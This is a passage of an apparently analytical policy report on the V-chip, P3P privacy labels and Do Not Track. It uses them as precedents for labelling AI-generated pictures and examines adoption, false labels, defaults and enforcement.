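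Many families did not get as far as the menus. Thirty-five per cent said that their television could not block programmes by rating, although the researchers had told them during a home visit that it could. The FCC's *V-Chip*, a guide for consumers, advised people to check the packaging to see whether their set had a V-chip.

The ratings were another obstacle because many parents did not understand them. Only seven of the 110 mothers could name any of the ratings for children's programmes, and five knew that D meant suggestive dialogue. In Kaiser's 2001 survey, 62% of parents understood V but 5% understood D. A later Kaiser survey, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that 8% of parents with young children wrongly thought FV meant "family viewing".

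### When researchers did the set-up

Because so many mothers had struggled with the chip, the researchers ran a follow-up with 28 families. They visited each home, programmed the V-chip as the parents wished and asked the family to leave it on for a month. The mothers then filled in a questionnaire and discussed the experience in focus groups.

Their median satisfaction was 8 out of 10. Of the 25 mothers who answered whether they would keep using the chip, 23 said they were very likely (16) or somewhat likely (seven) to do so, and two said they were not at all likely. By comparison, nine of the 110 families who had to set up the chip themselves had it on.

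Most had blocked only TV-MA, or TV-14 and above, which rarely affected their children's favourite programmes. They valued the chip mainly as protection against anything unsuitable a child might come across while changing channels. The average family in the follow-up owned four televisions, and several parents pointed out that a determined child could go to one without a V-chip.

The contrast between 23 of 25 and nine of 110 overstates the effect of easier set-up. The 28 families had agreed in advance to keep the chip on, there was no comparison group, and the mothers were predicting their own behaviour to the people who had just helped them. Nobody checked a year later whether they were still using it. Both studies also cover few families, all in one city, with children in a narrow age range and one model of television from 1999. They are good evidence that set-up stopped some parents who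 would have liked to use the chip, but they don't show what share of all parents that was.

They also don't test a factory default, because the researchers asked each family what it wanted and set the chip accordingly. A manufacturer would have to pick one level for everybody, including households with no children. If that level blocked TV-MA, many adults would first learn about the V-chip when their programme went black, and would turn it off. A television that asked the owner to choose during its first set-up would come closer to what the researchers did.

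Manufacturers could ship an AI label reader switched on if it only displayed information, because it would block nothing and users wouldn't have to choose a level first. This would avoid most of the obstacles that the Philadelphia families met, but it would not help people understand the label, which those families also found difficult.

### Whether low use means failure

Some people deny that these numbers show failure. The Technology Liberation Front's *distorting numbers in the debate over parental controls* (2007), a post on a technology-policy blog, argues that many families prefer household rules about what children may watch. In Kaiser's 2007 survey of 1,008 parents, 65% said they could closely monitor their children's media use, according to Common Sense Media's *New Kaiser Study Shows Parents Monitor Media but are Still Concerned* (2007).

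The Philadelphia results support part of this defence. Of the families that never tried the chip, 32% said they did not need it and another 23% said they trusted their children to choose. A parent who watches television with a six-year-old has little use for a device that blocks programmes when no adult is there. But some of the low use reflects poor design. Families that did not believe their television had the feature had not decided against using it, and neither had the ten that tried it and could not make it work.

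Parents used the ratings much more than the chip. In 2001, 56% of parents had used the ratings to decide what their children could watch, eight times the share who used the V-chip, and 92% of those who had used the ratings found them useful. Parents didn't need the chip to see a programme's rating, because it also appears in the corner of the screen for the first 15 seconds and in many television listings. Most parents who used the labels read them for themselves instead of having the television block programmes automatically, as Congress had hoped.

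This suggests that many people will consult a label without software acting for them, which is encouraging for labels they can see. But broadcasters showed the rating on screen, so parents could read it without a V-chip, while people can't read hidden AI labels without software. The argument that people may not need the tool is also weaker for AI labels, because someone who never checks where a picture came from can pass a fake on to thousands of others, while a parent who leaves the V-chip off mostly affects their own household.

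### Wrong ratings and missing ratings

Even when switched on, the V-chip is only as accurate as the ratings it reads. Producers and networks rate their own programmes, and a stricter rating may reduce their audience, so they have some reason to be lenient. In 2001, 40% of parents who had used the ratings thought most programmes were rated inaccurately, while 51% thought most were rated accurately.

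The industry's evidence suggests that few ratings are wrong. The Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA say that quarterly spot checks, which began in 2020, have led to an average of only two changes a year. Small groups from the industry's monitoring board, each with one member from a public-interest organisation, select programmes at random and review their ratings. But the people who write and apply the standard are largely checking their own work, and applying it consistently would not reassure parents who disagree with it. Neither the poll nor the spot checks can establish how many ratings are wrong.

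Much of television also carries no rating, including news, sports, advertisements, and most home shopping and religious programmes. In the Philadelphia focus groups, mothers complained that the chip let through commercials, news and trailers for other programmes. A child watching a TV-G film with the chip on could still see an advertisement for a horror series.

Some sets let parents block everything without a rating, but that would also block the news and most sport. PICS users faced the same choice between blocking too little and too much, though the problem is far less severe for television because most programmes have ratings. The same problem will arise in browsers with AI labels for as long as most pictures carry no provenance data, because viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing label.

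### The FCC's 2026 inquiry into what the labels say

In April 2026 the FCC opened an inquiry into whether the ratings still give parents the information they want. The notice, FCC (2026), cites complaints of "ratings creep", in which programmes with mature content receive ratings for young children. The FCC also asks whether the monitoring board is too close to the industry, noting that half of its 16 listed members are media companies and four more are trade associations that media companies fund. In the most disputed questions, the FCC asks whether programmes rated TV-Y, TV-Y7 or TV-G that contain "discussion or promotion of gender identity themes" should have a different rating or an added description.

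FCC chairman Brendan Carr argues that parents have a right to know when programmes for young children include transgender or nonbinary themes. Supporters of a new label for these themes include Senator Jim Banks and the group Concerned Women for America, and 47 House Republicans backed one in July, according to Winslow (2026), *House Republicans Urge FCC to Require Create LGBTQ+ Content Labels*. In the supporters' view, a label takes nothing off the air and families can ignore it.

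Senator Edward Markey, who wrote the V-chip law when he was in the House, replied that the inquiry turns the V-chip "from a parental-control tool into a culture-war weapon". Markey (2026) argues that such a label would itself convey to viewers that transgender people are something children may need protection from. He adds that the FCC licenses broadcasters and reviews media mergers, so companies may feel pressure to comply even if the agency only asks questions. The industry argues in its filing that the FCC's power to write ratings lapsed in March 1998, when the agency accepted the industry's system, and that government involvement in rating programmes would raise serious First Amendment concerns.

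The Future of Free Speech's *FCC Public Comment May 2026* (2026) adds the practical objection that the FCC's wording could cover any programme with a transgender character, whatever the story is about, and does not explain when a character becomes a "theme", so a network would have to guess.

The dispute continued into late September. On September 22, Carr wrote to 68 House Democrats who had opposed the new labels, calling their position extreme (Hearn, 2026, *Carr Slams House Democrats Opposed to Alerting Parents to LGBTQ Content*).

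The inquiry is some evidence for the objection that a labelling mandate invites the government to influence what labels say. Congress tried to prevent this by leaving the ratings to the industry and excluding political and religious content, but people disagree about whether gender identity falls under that exclusion. Officials could press for new labels without a V-chip, and political pressure produced the first ratings before any set had to read them. But the chip gives a new label more effect, because televisions can block the programs that carry it. The current rule, eCFR's *Program blocking technology requirements for television receivers*, requires digital sets to be able to respond to changes in the rating system, so a new label could work on many televisions that people already own.

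A label saying that an AI system made a picture leaves less to argue about than a rating of what suits children, because it makes a narrower claim. But once every browser has to read labels, legislators could ask for others, such as labels for political content or disputed claims. Limiting the requirement to labels about a file's origin would offer some protection against this.

An official's influence over one rating system would also matter less if viewers could choose whose labels their device reads. In 1998, a group called OKTV asked the FCC to require this choice, hoping to offer parents independent ratings based on medical and social research. Manufacturers objected that several rating systems would make sets more expensive and confuse parents, and the FCC decided not to require it. *House Dems `Strongly Oppose’ FCC Attempts to `Censor’ Transgender Content* (Winslow, 2026) reports that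 13 Republican state attorneys general revived part of the idea in 2026, when they asked the FCC to create a separate system in which viewers rate programmes themselves.

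## P3P: labels that browsers read but did not check

Microsoft shipped Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001 with the label reader already switched on, which avoided the V-chip's main problem. The labels were websites' privacy policies in P3P format. If an advertiser's label was missing, or described practices that Microsoft considered unacceptable, the browser automatically blocked the advertiser's tracking cookies. Tens of thousands of sites later posted labels. Many were wrong or meaningless, and the browser accepted almost all of them.

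### A long policy and a short one

The W3C began formal work on P3P in 1997, when Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, were taking an interest in online privacy. Written privacy policies were already too much to read. Cranor's *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2012) cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the policy of every site they visit just once. The designers first wanted browsers to negotiate with websites over privacy, but they dropped the idea because it was complicated, companies showed little interest and it might not have helped consumers. The W3C (2002) issued the finished standard in April 2002.

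A full P3P policy is a file in XML, a structured text format. The site fills it in like a multiple-choice form, choosing from 17 categories of data, 12 purposes, six kinds of recipient and five rules on how long it keeps the data. A browser first looks for an index file, usually at a fixed address on the site, that lists which policy covers which pages. It can then fetch the right policy and compare it with the user's settings. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a shopper who has asked for a warning whenever a site wants her telephone number. Her browser shows no warning while she looks through a catalogue, then warns her at the checkout.

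The compact policy summarizes a site's privacy policy for cookies, the small files that a site stores in the browser and gets back on later visits. The site sends it with the cookie as a series of three-letter codes, or tokens. A fourth letter can show that a practice happens only if the user opts in ("i") or unless the user opts out ("o"). The standard made compact policies optional, but any site that used one had to make its statements in good faith and also publish a full policy.

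Internet Explorer used only the compact policy to make decisions about cookies. According to Microsoft's *Internet Explorer Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) Standards Support Document*, the browser downloaded a full policy only when the user asked to see it, and did not validate much of what it displayed.

### What Internet Explorer looked for

By default, Internet Explorer rejected third-party cookies that had no compact policy or an "unsatisfactory" one. Third-party cookies come from a different site than the one in the address bar, such as an advertising network whose banner appears on a newspaper's page. The browser accepted cookies from the site the user was visiting, but deleted those with an unsatisfactory policy when the user closed it. Cookies with no policy stayed, but did not work when the site later appeared as a third party on another site's page.

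Microsoft (2001) called a policy unsatisfactory if the site used personally identifiable information for secondary purposes without giving the user a choice. The browser applied this as a test on pairs of tokens, which *Privacy in Internet Explorer*, Microsoft's guide for web developers, sets out. A policy failed if it contained at least one token from each of these groups, and the token from the second group had no "i" or "o" attached:

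- **Data:** PHY (postal address or telephone number), ONL (email address), GOV (government identity number), FIN (financial details).
- **Use or recipient:** IVA, IVD, CON, TEL or OTP (analysis of individuals, decisions about them, marketing contact, telemarketing, other purposes); SAM, OTR, UNR or PUB (four kinds of outside recipient).

The guide's example is an invented company, Blue Yonder Airlines, which shares demographic details, such as gender and postcode, with other companies for analysis that doesn't identify anyone. It also collects email addresses from customers who agree to be contacted, and keeps those to itself. Its compact policy is CAO PSA CONi OTR OUR DEM ONL. DEM stands for the demographic details, PSA for the analysis, CONi for contact by consent, and OUR for the airline and its agents. CAO means that customers can see their contact details.

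This policy fails the test because it contains ONL and OTR. The airline does not share email addresses, but a compact policy puts all the tokens in one list, which does not show which data goes to which recipient. The guide warns of this problem and suggests using two cookies with separate policies, both of which pass. A browser could therefore block an honest company's cookie unless someone on its staff understood the format well enough to split the policy.

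A company that sent nonsense had no such trouble:

| Sent with a third-party cookie | What the test found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No compact policy | No policy | Blocked |
| CAO PSA CONi OTR OUR DEM ONL | ONL together with OTR | Blocked |
| CAO PSA OTR DEM | No data token from the list | Accepted |
| CAO CONi ONL OUR | ONL, but only opt-in contact | Accepted |
| AMZN | No token from either group | Accepted |

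Internet Explorer searched for forbidden pairs of tokens and accepted everything else, without checking whether the tokens existed or whether the required ones were there. Two sensible-looking rules in the standard led to the same result. Sites declare only what they do, so a missing token means that the site does not engage in that practice. Browsers should also ignore tokens they do not recognise, as Microsoft's Dean Hachamovitch pointed out in remarks quoted by the legal news service Out-Law. If a policy contains only AMZN, a browser that ignores the token is left with an empty policy, which describes a site that collects no data.

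### Labels appeared quickly

The default put pressure on websites even before the standard was final. In October 2001, eWeek's *IE* reported that the default was causing problems for internet companies. BetaNews' *IE6 Privacy Features Cause Advertising Headache* quotes an internal AOL document, according to which the company's banner ads were producing error pages because they had no P3P header. By April 2002, six of the ten most popular sites and 30% of the top 100 had adopted P3P, according to figures from Cranor, who chaired the group that wrote the standard (KDnuggets, *W3C approves P3P (Platform for Privacy Preferences)*, 2002).

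Browsers supported PICS too, but few sites posted labels for it. With P3P, a site without a label lost something it wanted. Adoption was highest among those with the most to lose, popular sites and companies that relied on third-party cookies, and modest elsewhere. *P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) found full policies on 10% of the sites that came up in typical searches and on 21% of those in shopping searches.

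### The Token Attempt study

In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) tested whether compact policies were coherent. In August 2010 their software visited 55,636 addresses. Most came from the records of a privacy search engine, and the rest included the 100 most-visited sites, sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, and advertising networks. The software collected compact policies from 33,139 sites and checked them for tokens that do not exist, required tokens that were missing, and tokens that contradicted each other. Some sites, for example, declared both that they kept no data and that they kept it indefinitely.

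| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compact policies with at least one error | 11,176 of 33,139 | 34% |
| Compact policies without a full policy | 26,123 of 33,139 | 79% |
| Most-visited sites with an error | 21 of the 48 that had a compact policy | 44% |
| Policies with errors that Internet Explorer's default would accept | 10,913 of 11,176 | 98% |

Six hosting domains accounted for nearly 40% of the faulty policies, and counting each domain once lowers the first figure, the error rate, to 24%. Some errors were innocent typing mistakes, such as TIA for TAI, and the researchers did not count the most common harmless error. But they could not use software to test whether a policy was true, so a false policy with valid syntax could count as error-free.

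The 98% figure does not by itself show that sites wrote faulty policies to get past the filter, because the filter also accepted more than 99% of the error-free policies. It would have rejected 381 of all 33,139 policies. Either nearly all the sites had good privacy practices or the filter was easy to satisfy. The strings that sites posted suggest the second explanation.

### AMZN, HONK and copied policies

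Amazon's compact policy was a single made-up token, AMZN. The film database IMDb used IMDB, and Facebook used HONK in 2009. By 2010 Facebook had changed its policy to two real tokens, DSP LAW. DSP means that there are ways to settle privacy disputes, and LAW means that the written policy refers to a law, but neither describes any collection or use of data. Hulu's policy contained a misspelt token and NID, which means that a site keeps nothing that could identify a person, although Hulu's written policy mentioned linking personal information to cookies.

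Most sites with bad policies were much less prominent, and many had copied their policies. Microsoft's support website recommended the policy "CAO PSA OUR" to developers whose pages broke because Internet Explorer treated content inside a frame as third-party. That policy lacks required tokens. Leon and colleagues found it on 2,756 sites, nearly a quarter of all those with errors. Only 31 of the 2,756 had a full policy. Microsoft removed the page soon after the study appeared.

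A post on the O'Reilly technology blog offered a longer string, which would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". The study found it on 4,360 sites, 12 of which had a full policy. The string contains no detectable error, so the study counted all these sites as correct. The researchers then looked for written policies on 30 of them. They could find none on half of them, and none of the policies they did find properly matched the string. If the other sites with this string were no better, the overall share of sites with a faulty or false policy would rise from 34% to about 47%.

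The 30 sites included the Harvard economics department's and a page on the US House of Representatives' domain. Such sites probably had little to hide. They or their software suppliers wanted a page to work, and copying a line was quicker than learning P3P. A popular question-and-answer site offered a sample line but warned developers that it had to match their real practices and that anything else was lying to users. Leon and colleagues did not find that sample on any of the sites they studied.

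Sites with outside certification did no better. Of the 391 sites with a TRUSTe seal and a compact policy, 134 (34.3%) had errors, compared with 33.7% of the whole sample. Cranor reports that TRUSTe's president later acknowledged that its routine reviews did not cover P3P. TRUSTe certified the policy that people could read but did not check that the version for browsers agreed with it.

### How support ended

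Netscape 7 also read P3P, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never did. The working group closed in 2006 because too few companies were taking part, and it left version 1.1 as an unfinished note. That version let sites group tokens in a compact policy, which would have solved Blue Yonder's problem, but Internet Explorer never adopted it. For most of the time that sites posted P3P policies, they were writing them for one browser, and nobody was maintaining the standard.

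In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding, a statement on which consumers "can be expected to rely", in the words that Leon and colleagues quote. The FTC already acted against companies with deceptive written privacy policies, and it appeared to have the power to do the same for P3P policies. But according to Cranor, no regulator had taken public action over a P3P policy by June 2012.

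Private plaintiffs filed a class action in March 2011 accusing Amazon of using its compact policy to get around browsers' privacy settings. The judge dismissed it that December, largely because the plaintiffs had not alleged any harm, but in June 2012 allowed one claim in a revised complaint to go ahead. Other users sued Facebook and Google in early 2012. Lawyers in the Facebook case filed Leon and colleagues' study as an exhibit in December 2015, five years after it appeared. People were still litigating over what a site owed to users whose browsers relied on its tokens, 13 years after the regulators' statement.

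After the study, Facebook replaced its tokens with a sentence stating that it did not have a P3P policy, plus a link to an explanation. Google did much the same, with text that began "This is not a P3P policy!" Anyone who read these sentences would understand that they were not policies, but almost nobody looks at the headers that accompany a cookie. Internet Explorer found no forbidden tokens in the sentences and let the cookies through.

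In February 2012 Microsoft publicly accused Google of bypassing the privacy settings of Internet Explorer users. Whetstone replied for Google in *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting* that Microsoft had known of the problem for years, that Microsoft's own live.com and msn.com were among the sites with faulty policies, and that its support page had spread one of the most common workarounds. Leon and colleagues' data support the last two points.

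Microsoft then added an option to Internet Explorer 10 and 11 that rejected any policy containing an undefined token. In a test page shown in Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013), the ordinary setting accepted two cookies with bogus policies and the strict one refused them. But the strict option was in the advanced settings and off by default, so, as with the V-chip, users had to turn it on themselves. ITPro Today's *Should I turn on Internet Explorer's 'Enable Strict P3P Validation' option?* reports that the Windows 10 version of Internet Explorer 11 no longer offered the option, and that Microsoft was letting its support for P3P lapse.

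### Three explanations for the false labels

Cranor blames a lack of incentives and enforcement. Government pressure had produced P3P, but that pressure had eased by 2002. The cookie filter then gave companies a reason to post a policy, but not to make it accurate. An accurate label could also make a site look worse than no label. In early versions of Privacy Finder, a search engine that Cranor's group built, a red bird marked sites whose policies conflicted with the user's preferences. People rated those sites below ones that had no P3P policy, and the researchers replaced the birds with a meter.

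The companies blamed the format. Amazon complained on its site of the "binary limitations" of the code, and Whetstone argued that nobody could comply and still offer features such as Facebook's Like button or signing in to other sites with a Google account. They were partly right. The Blue Yonder example shows that a compact policy can make a company look worse than it is, and Cranor accepts that an accurate one would probably have got Facebook's cookies blocked. But Cranor attributes this only partly to the missing grouping. The other reason Cranor gives is that Facebook did not let users opt out of tracking, which is the practice the filter existed to block.

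The format's limits also cannot explain AMZN. A company that found the vocabulary too crude could have chosen the nearest tokens and explained the rest in its full policy, as the standard specified. The companies with the most at stake seem to have managed the syntax. Google's own DoubleClick advertising cookies complied with P3P, according to a newspaper report that Whetstone cites, and 10 of the 11 advertising networks in the study whose opt-out cookies carried compact policies had no detectable errors. That is a small group, however, and Cranor is defending a vocabulary that she helped to write.

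Leon and colleagues partly blame the browser. If Internet Explorer had treated faulty policies as unsatisfactory, companies would have had a reason to correct them. The researchers add that other errors, harder for software to detect, might then have become more common. The O'Reilly string suggests they would have, because it passes every check in the study and any company whose faulty policy was rejected could have pasted it in within a minute.

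A strict check from the start would still have helped regulators. A company that posts AMZN can argue that it has made no statement about privacy. If the browser had refused such strings, the company would have had to choose between losing its cookie and making a specific false claim, which is much easier to prosecute. By 2012 Microsoft could not easily switch to strict checking, because features on thousands of sites depended on the lenient version and would have stopped working only in Internet Explorer.

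TRUSTe's president gave another explanation, that consumers ignored P3P. They certainly did in Internet Explorer, where the only sign of it was a small icon of an eye behind a no-entry symbol. But Cranor describes a laboratory study in which 89 people used a search engine to buy products with their own credit cards, and the researchers made the shops with the best privacy policies the most expensive. Most people chose the cheapest shop when they saw no privacy icons, but a significant number paid extra for privacy when icons appeared beside the search results. In any case, the cookie filter worked without users' attention, so their indifference cannot explain why the labels it read were false.

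The explanations are compatible, but enforcement matters most. A better vocabulary would have made it easier for companies with acceptable practices to describe them honestly, and a stricter browser would have rejected nonsensical policies. Neither would have stopped a company from choosing tokens that misrepresented its practices.

### Adoption and truth

The first of the six steps requires someone to attach a label, and a true one. P3P is a reason to split it in two:

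P(labelled) = P(a label is attached) × P(it is true | it is attached)

Internet Explorer's default raised the first factor and probably lowered the second, because it brought in sites that cared only about their cookies. Let V be what a company gains by keeping its cookie, p the chance that anyone punishes it for a false policy, and F the penalty. If a true policy would get the cookie blocked, a false one pays whenever

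V > p × F

With no public enforcement, p was close to zero, so almost any V was enough to make a false label worthwhile. A site with harmless practices could keep its cookie by telling the truth, but working out an accurate policy took effort, c, while copying one took almost none. Copying therefore made sense whenever c was greater than p × F. This explains how a university department can end up with a false privacy label that only saves it an afternoon's work.

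Making the default tougher on missing labels increases V and leaves p and F unchanged. A law requiring Firefox, Safari and Chrome to adopt Internet Explorer's rule would have had the same effect. More sites would have posted policies, and more sites would have copied one. The users' side of the scheme, where the V-chip failed, already worked because the cookie filter was present and ran without anyone having to notice it.

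A browser that warned about every picture without provenance data would put publishers under similar pressure. They would add whatever data made the warning disappear, and a small newspaper might well copy from a web forum a setting that declares every picture an unedited photograph. A browser can prevent part of this because it can verify a signature, whereas it could never verify a P3P token. But a valid signature shows only who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement's accuracy would still depend on the newspaper's honesty and on someone outside the browser checking it.

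## Do Not Track: a request that sites were free to ignore

Do Not Track reversed the roles in P3P. The browser sent its user's preference, and each website or advertising company decided how to respond. Most ignored it, and no US law required them to honor it.

### One character each way

When a browser requests a page or an image, it sends headers, which are short lines of text with details such as the browser's name and the user's language. If the user preferred not to be tracked, Do Not Track added the header "DNT: 1" to every request, including requests to the advertising companies whose content appeared on the page. "DNT: 0" meant that the user allowed tracking. If the user had not chosen, the browser was supposed to send no DNT header.

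A site could report its status in a header called Tk, which also started with a single character. Fielding and Singer (2019), in *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, the final version of the specification, define these replies among others:

| Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | The site does not track |
| T | The site might track |
| C | The site believes that this user has already consented |
| P | The site will not use the data until it has confirmed consent, and will delete or anonymise it within 48 hours if there was none |
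| D | The site is unable or unwilling to respect the request |

The specification did not define what a site had to do when it received a 1. The working group left that to a second document, which its members never agreed on.

Adding Do Not Track to a browser was trivial. Soghoian (2011), in *The History of the Do Not Track Header*, recalls that a colleague wrote the first prototype in a few minutes. An advertising company that wanted to comply, however, had to change what it collected and give up some revenue. The browser could not check whether a company's reply of N was true, because the company kept its records on its own servers. Internet Explorer had been unable to check P3P policies for the same reason.

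### From prototype to closure

In 2007, privacy groups asked the FTC to publish a list of the domains that advertisers used for tracking, so that browsers could block them. The list would have let browsers enforce a user's choice not to be tracked, but the FTC never published it.

Each advertising network had its own opt-out cookie, and users lost all of them whenever they cleared their cookies. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, wrote a Firefox add-on that preserved more than 100 of these opt-out cookies. The add-on needed an update for every new network, whereas a header could reach every company at once.

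In July 2009, Soghoian and Sid Stamm built an add-on that sent two headers. One asked companies to stop using people's browsing to target advertisements, and the other asked them to stop tracking altogether. Many companies' opt-outs covered only targeting, and Soghoian hoped that each company would honour at least one of the headers. None of the advertising firms that heard the proposal showed interest. Advertising networks would not look for a header that browsers did not send, and browser makers saw no point in adding one until networks looked for it, a deadlock similar to the one over UHF television.

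The FTC prompted browser makers to add Do Not Track. In December 2010 its staff recommended a persistent browser setting, and the FTC said that industry efforts to regulate itself had been "too slow". According to Hoyt (2020), in *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track*, Firefox added the signal in January 2011, Internet Explorer in March and Safari in April. Chrome followed in November 2012.

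A W3C working group began meeting in September 2011 to agree on a standard. Its members soon divided over what sites should do when they received the header. Soghoian had avoided this question by sending two headers, but only one was left. Web Policy's *The Trouble with ID Cookies* (2012) describes the advertising industry as wanting to keep collecting data and accept little more than a limit on targeting, which critics called "Do Not Target". Privacy advocates wanted to limit the collection itself.

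Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed people on both sides for *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*. At a preparatory workshop, participants hummed to show which definition of tracking they preferred, and they split about evenly among three. By March 2014 the group had held 105 teleconferences, typically 90 minutes long, and still had not settled on a definition. Members also disagreed about technical facts, such as whether scrambling a user's identifier was enough to make data anonymous.

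In July 2013 the W3C rejected changes proposed by the Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's main self-regulatory body, and kept working from its own draft. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher on the privacy side, told CNNMoney (2013) that the parties were further apart than ever, and resigned from the W3C group that month. The alliance left in September, though several of its member associations stayed. Its managing director complained in a letter, printed in AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits ‘Do Not Track’ Group*, that the group had not defined "tracking" or the harm it wanted to prevent.

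The final specification defines tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across multiple contexts, such as sites run by different companies, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context where the activity took place. By then few companies cared, and the W3C closed the group on January 17, 2019, because, according to Jia (2019), adoption "has not proceeded".

Apple removed the signal from Safari that March, and Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in February 2025. Chrome and Edge still offered it then, switched off by default.

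### Internet Explorer 10 and the default

Microsoft announced in May 2012 that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. It said this would give people more control over their data, and predicted that they would prefer products designed with privacy in mind. In August it added a notice to the set-up screen of Windows 8. Accepting the "express" settings turned the signal on, but people could turn it off by customising their settings.

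The Digital Advertising Alliance answered that its members did not have to honour such a signal, because it represented the browser maker's choice. "Machine-driven do not track does not represent user choice", it argued in a statement quoted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification, changed Apache, a widely used web-server program, so that it deleted the header from any request sent by Internet Explorer 10, including requests from users who did want to send it.

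These critics had a reasonable point, because a site can learn less about users' choices from a signal that is on by default. Suppose ten users in a hundred would turn the signal on themselves, and two in a hundred would turn it off if it were on by default. When the default is off, everyone who sends the signal has chosen it. When the default is on, 98 send it, and a site cannot pick out the ten who would have chosen it themselves. Fielding and Singer write that a default would make the header's presence "meaningless". A participant interviewed by Tene and Hughes said that members of the group had also worked for a year on the assumption that the signal would be off by default.

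The Hill's *'Do Not Track' effort at a standstill* reports that privacy advocates and government officials praised Microsoft. Their best argument is that leaving the signal off is also a default. Where no law applied, the specification let sites interpret a missing header more or less as they liked, so a user who had never seen the setting could be tracked as if they had agreed. *To Track or "Do Not Track"* (Tene and Polonetsky, 2012) cites a survey in which 66% of US adults did not want websites to show them tailored advertisements. This suggests that companies would have been right more often if they had assumed that users who sent no signal objected to tracking.

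Microsoft stopped turning Do Not Track on by default in April 2015, saying that the draft standard now required users to choose the setting deliberately. The draft did require this, but the rule favoured advertisers, who knew that most users never change a default.

The objection about user choice does not apply to a browser that displays AI labels. A preference signal loses its meaning if the user never expressed the preference, but a label describes a picture, and its accuracy does not depend on whether the user asked to see it. The browser also does not need to convince another company that the user wanted the label displayed.

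In its statement, the alliance also complained that browser makers should not determine what information users receive. A social network could make the same complaint if a browser placed a warning beside its users' pictures. But ignoring the warning would not remove it, so the network would have to argue against it or find a way around it. The cookie filter in Internet Explorer 6 had put pressure on websites because the browser did the blocking, while the default in Internet Explorer 10 only added a request.

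### Many senders, few sites that complied

Enough people turned the signal on that sites would have found it hard to overlook. Gizmodo reported in 2018 that a quarter of American adults used it, according to a survey by the research company Forrester, and Hoyt gives 23% from a survey that year by the search company DuckDuckGo. Gizmodo's own records showed it switched on for 9% of visitors. Those records show what browsers sent, while the surveys rely on what people remember about their settings, but Gizmodo's readers are not a representative sample of American adults. Even 9% is slightly more than the 7% of parents who had programmed a V-chip in 2001.

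Hardly any large site acted on it:

| Company | Response to the signal |
|---|---|
| Google, Facebook | Never honoured it |
| Yahoo | Honoured it, then stopped in 2014 |
| Twitter | Honoured it, then stopped in May 2017 |
| Reddit | Honoured it, then stopped by 2018 |
| Pinterest, Medium | Still honoured it in 2020 |

Even the two that complied did different things. Pinterest stopped using data from other sites to target advertisements, and Medium stopped sending data to third parties. Google offered the setting in Chrome but ignored it in its own services.

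The signal could also slightly harm the people who sent it. Trackers can recognise a browser without cookies by combining small details about it, a method called fingerprinting, and an uncommon signal gives them one more detail. At Gizmodo's rate, only about one person in eleven sent the signal, so it helped sites distinguish those people from everyone else. Apple gave the risk of fingerprinting as its reason for removing the signal from Safari.

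The Do Not Track specification let users exempt sites they trusted, although Dennis Buchheim of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, told Gizmodo that Do Not Track was too blunt because users could not do this. A news site could ask a reader for permission to track, and the browser would then send a 0 to that site's advertisers while still sending a 1 elsewhere.

### California's AB 370

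California's AB 370, passed in 2013 and in effect since January 2014, covers commercial websites and online services that track Californians over time and across other companies' sites. Each must state in its privacy policy how it responds to Do Not Track signals or similar mechanisms, or link to a programme it follows that offers users a choice. Each must also disclose whether other companies may track its visitors. The law does not require any particular response to a signal.

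A site can meet the duty to disclose its response to Do Not Track by saying that it takes no action, and go on tracking. Reddit wrote in its policy that there was no accepted standard for responding and continued, "we do not take any action in response to this signal".

The law may even have made refusal the safest answer. IAPP's *It's time for the industry to answer DNT calls* explains that the FTC could pursue companies for deceptive claims but lacked the power to require compliance across the internet. A company therefore risked an FTC case if it promised to honour the signal and then failed to, but not if it openly ignored the signal. AB 370 also put the answer in the privacy policy, which is written for people, most of whom never read it. If California had required the Tk header instead, a browser could at least have warned its user about every site that replied D.

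Companies could be fined for ignoring the Do Not Call registry, the telephone equivalent of Do Not Track. By December 2010 the FTC had brought 64 cases against companies that called people on the registry and had obtained $60 million in civil penalties, according to its *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Do Not Track* (2010).

### Whether the industry had reason to fear failure

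Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who helped write the original technical proposal, told Gizmodo that advertisers joined the talks around 2011 because of the threat of federal legislation. He argued that as the threat faded, the long negotiations became useful to advertisers because they gave an appearance of self-regulation, which made a law seem unnecessary.

Early in 2011, Princeton CITP's *Some Technical Clarifications About Do Not Track* rated the odds of a bill being introduced as "quite good". FTC chairman Jon Leibowitz later said he would support legislation if there was no meaningful standard by the end of 2012, according to Consumer Watchdog. 2012 ended with no standard and no law. The alliance walked out nine months later, and Congress still did not act. Tene and Hughes conclude that participants faced no penalty for stalling. Mayer told Tene and Hughes that advertising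 groups had sent as many people as possible to make agreement harder, although he was on the opposing side.

The advertising industry did not know in advance that it would face no consequences if the W3C talks failed. AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocates in W3C Group Reach for Do Not Track Cyanide Pill* reported a general view that blunt legislation would become more likely if the talks collapsed. Advertisers therefore had some reason to worry, but the threat was too vague to make them accept a limit on data collection.

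There is also a rival explanation. Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed, on both sides, described Microsoft's default as a disaster for the talks. The two accounts fit together if A is what an agreement would cost the industry, q the chance of a law if the talks fail, and L what that law would cost. Agreement makes sense for the industry only if

A < q × L

Microsoft raised A because its browser had more than half of the desktop market and an agreement might have covered nearly all its users. Congress lowered q by not acting. Both changes made agreement less attractive, so the collapse in 2013 cannot show which mattered more.

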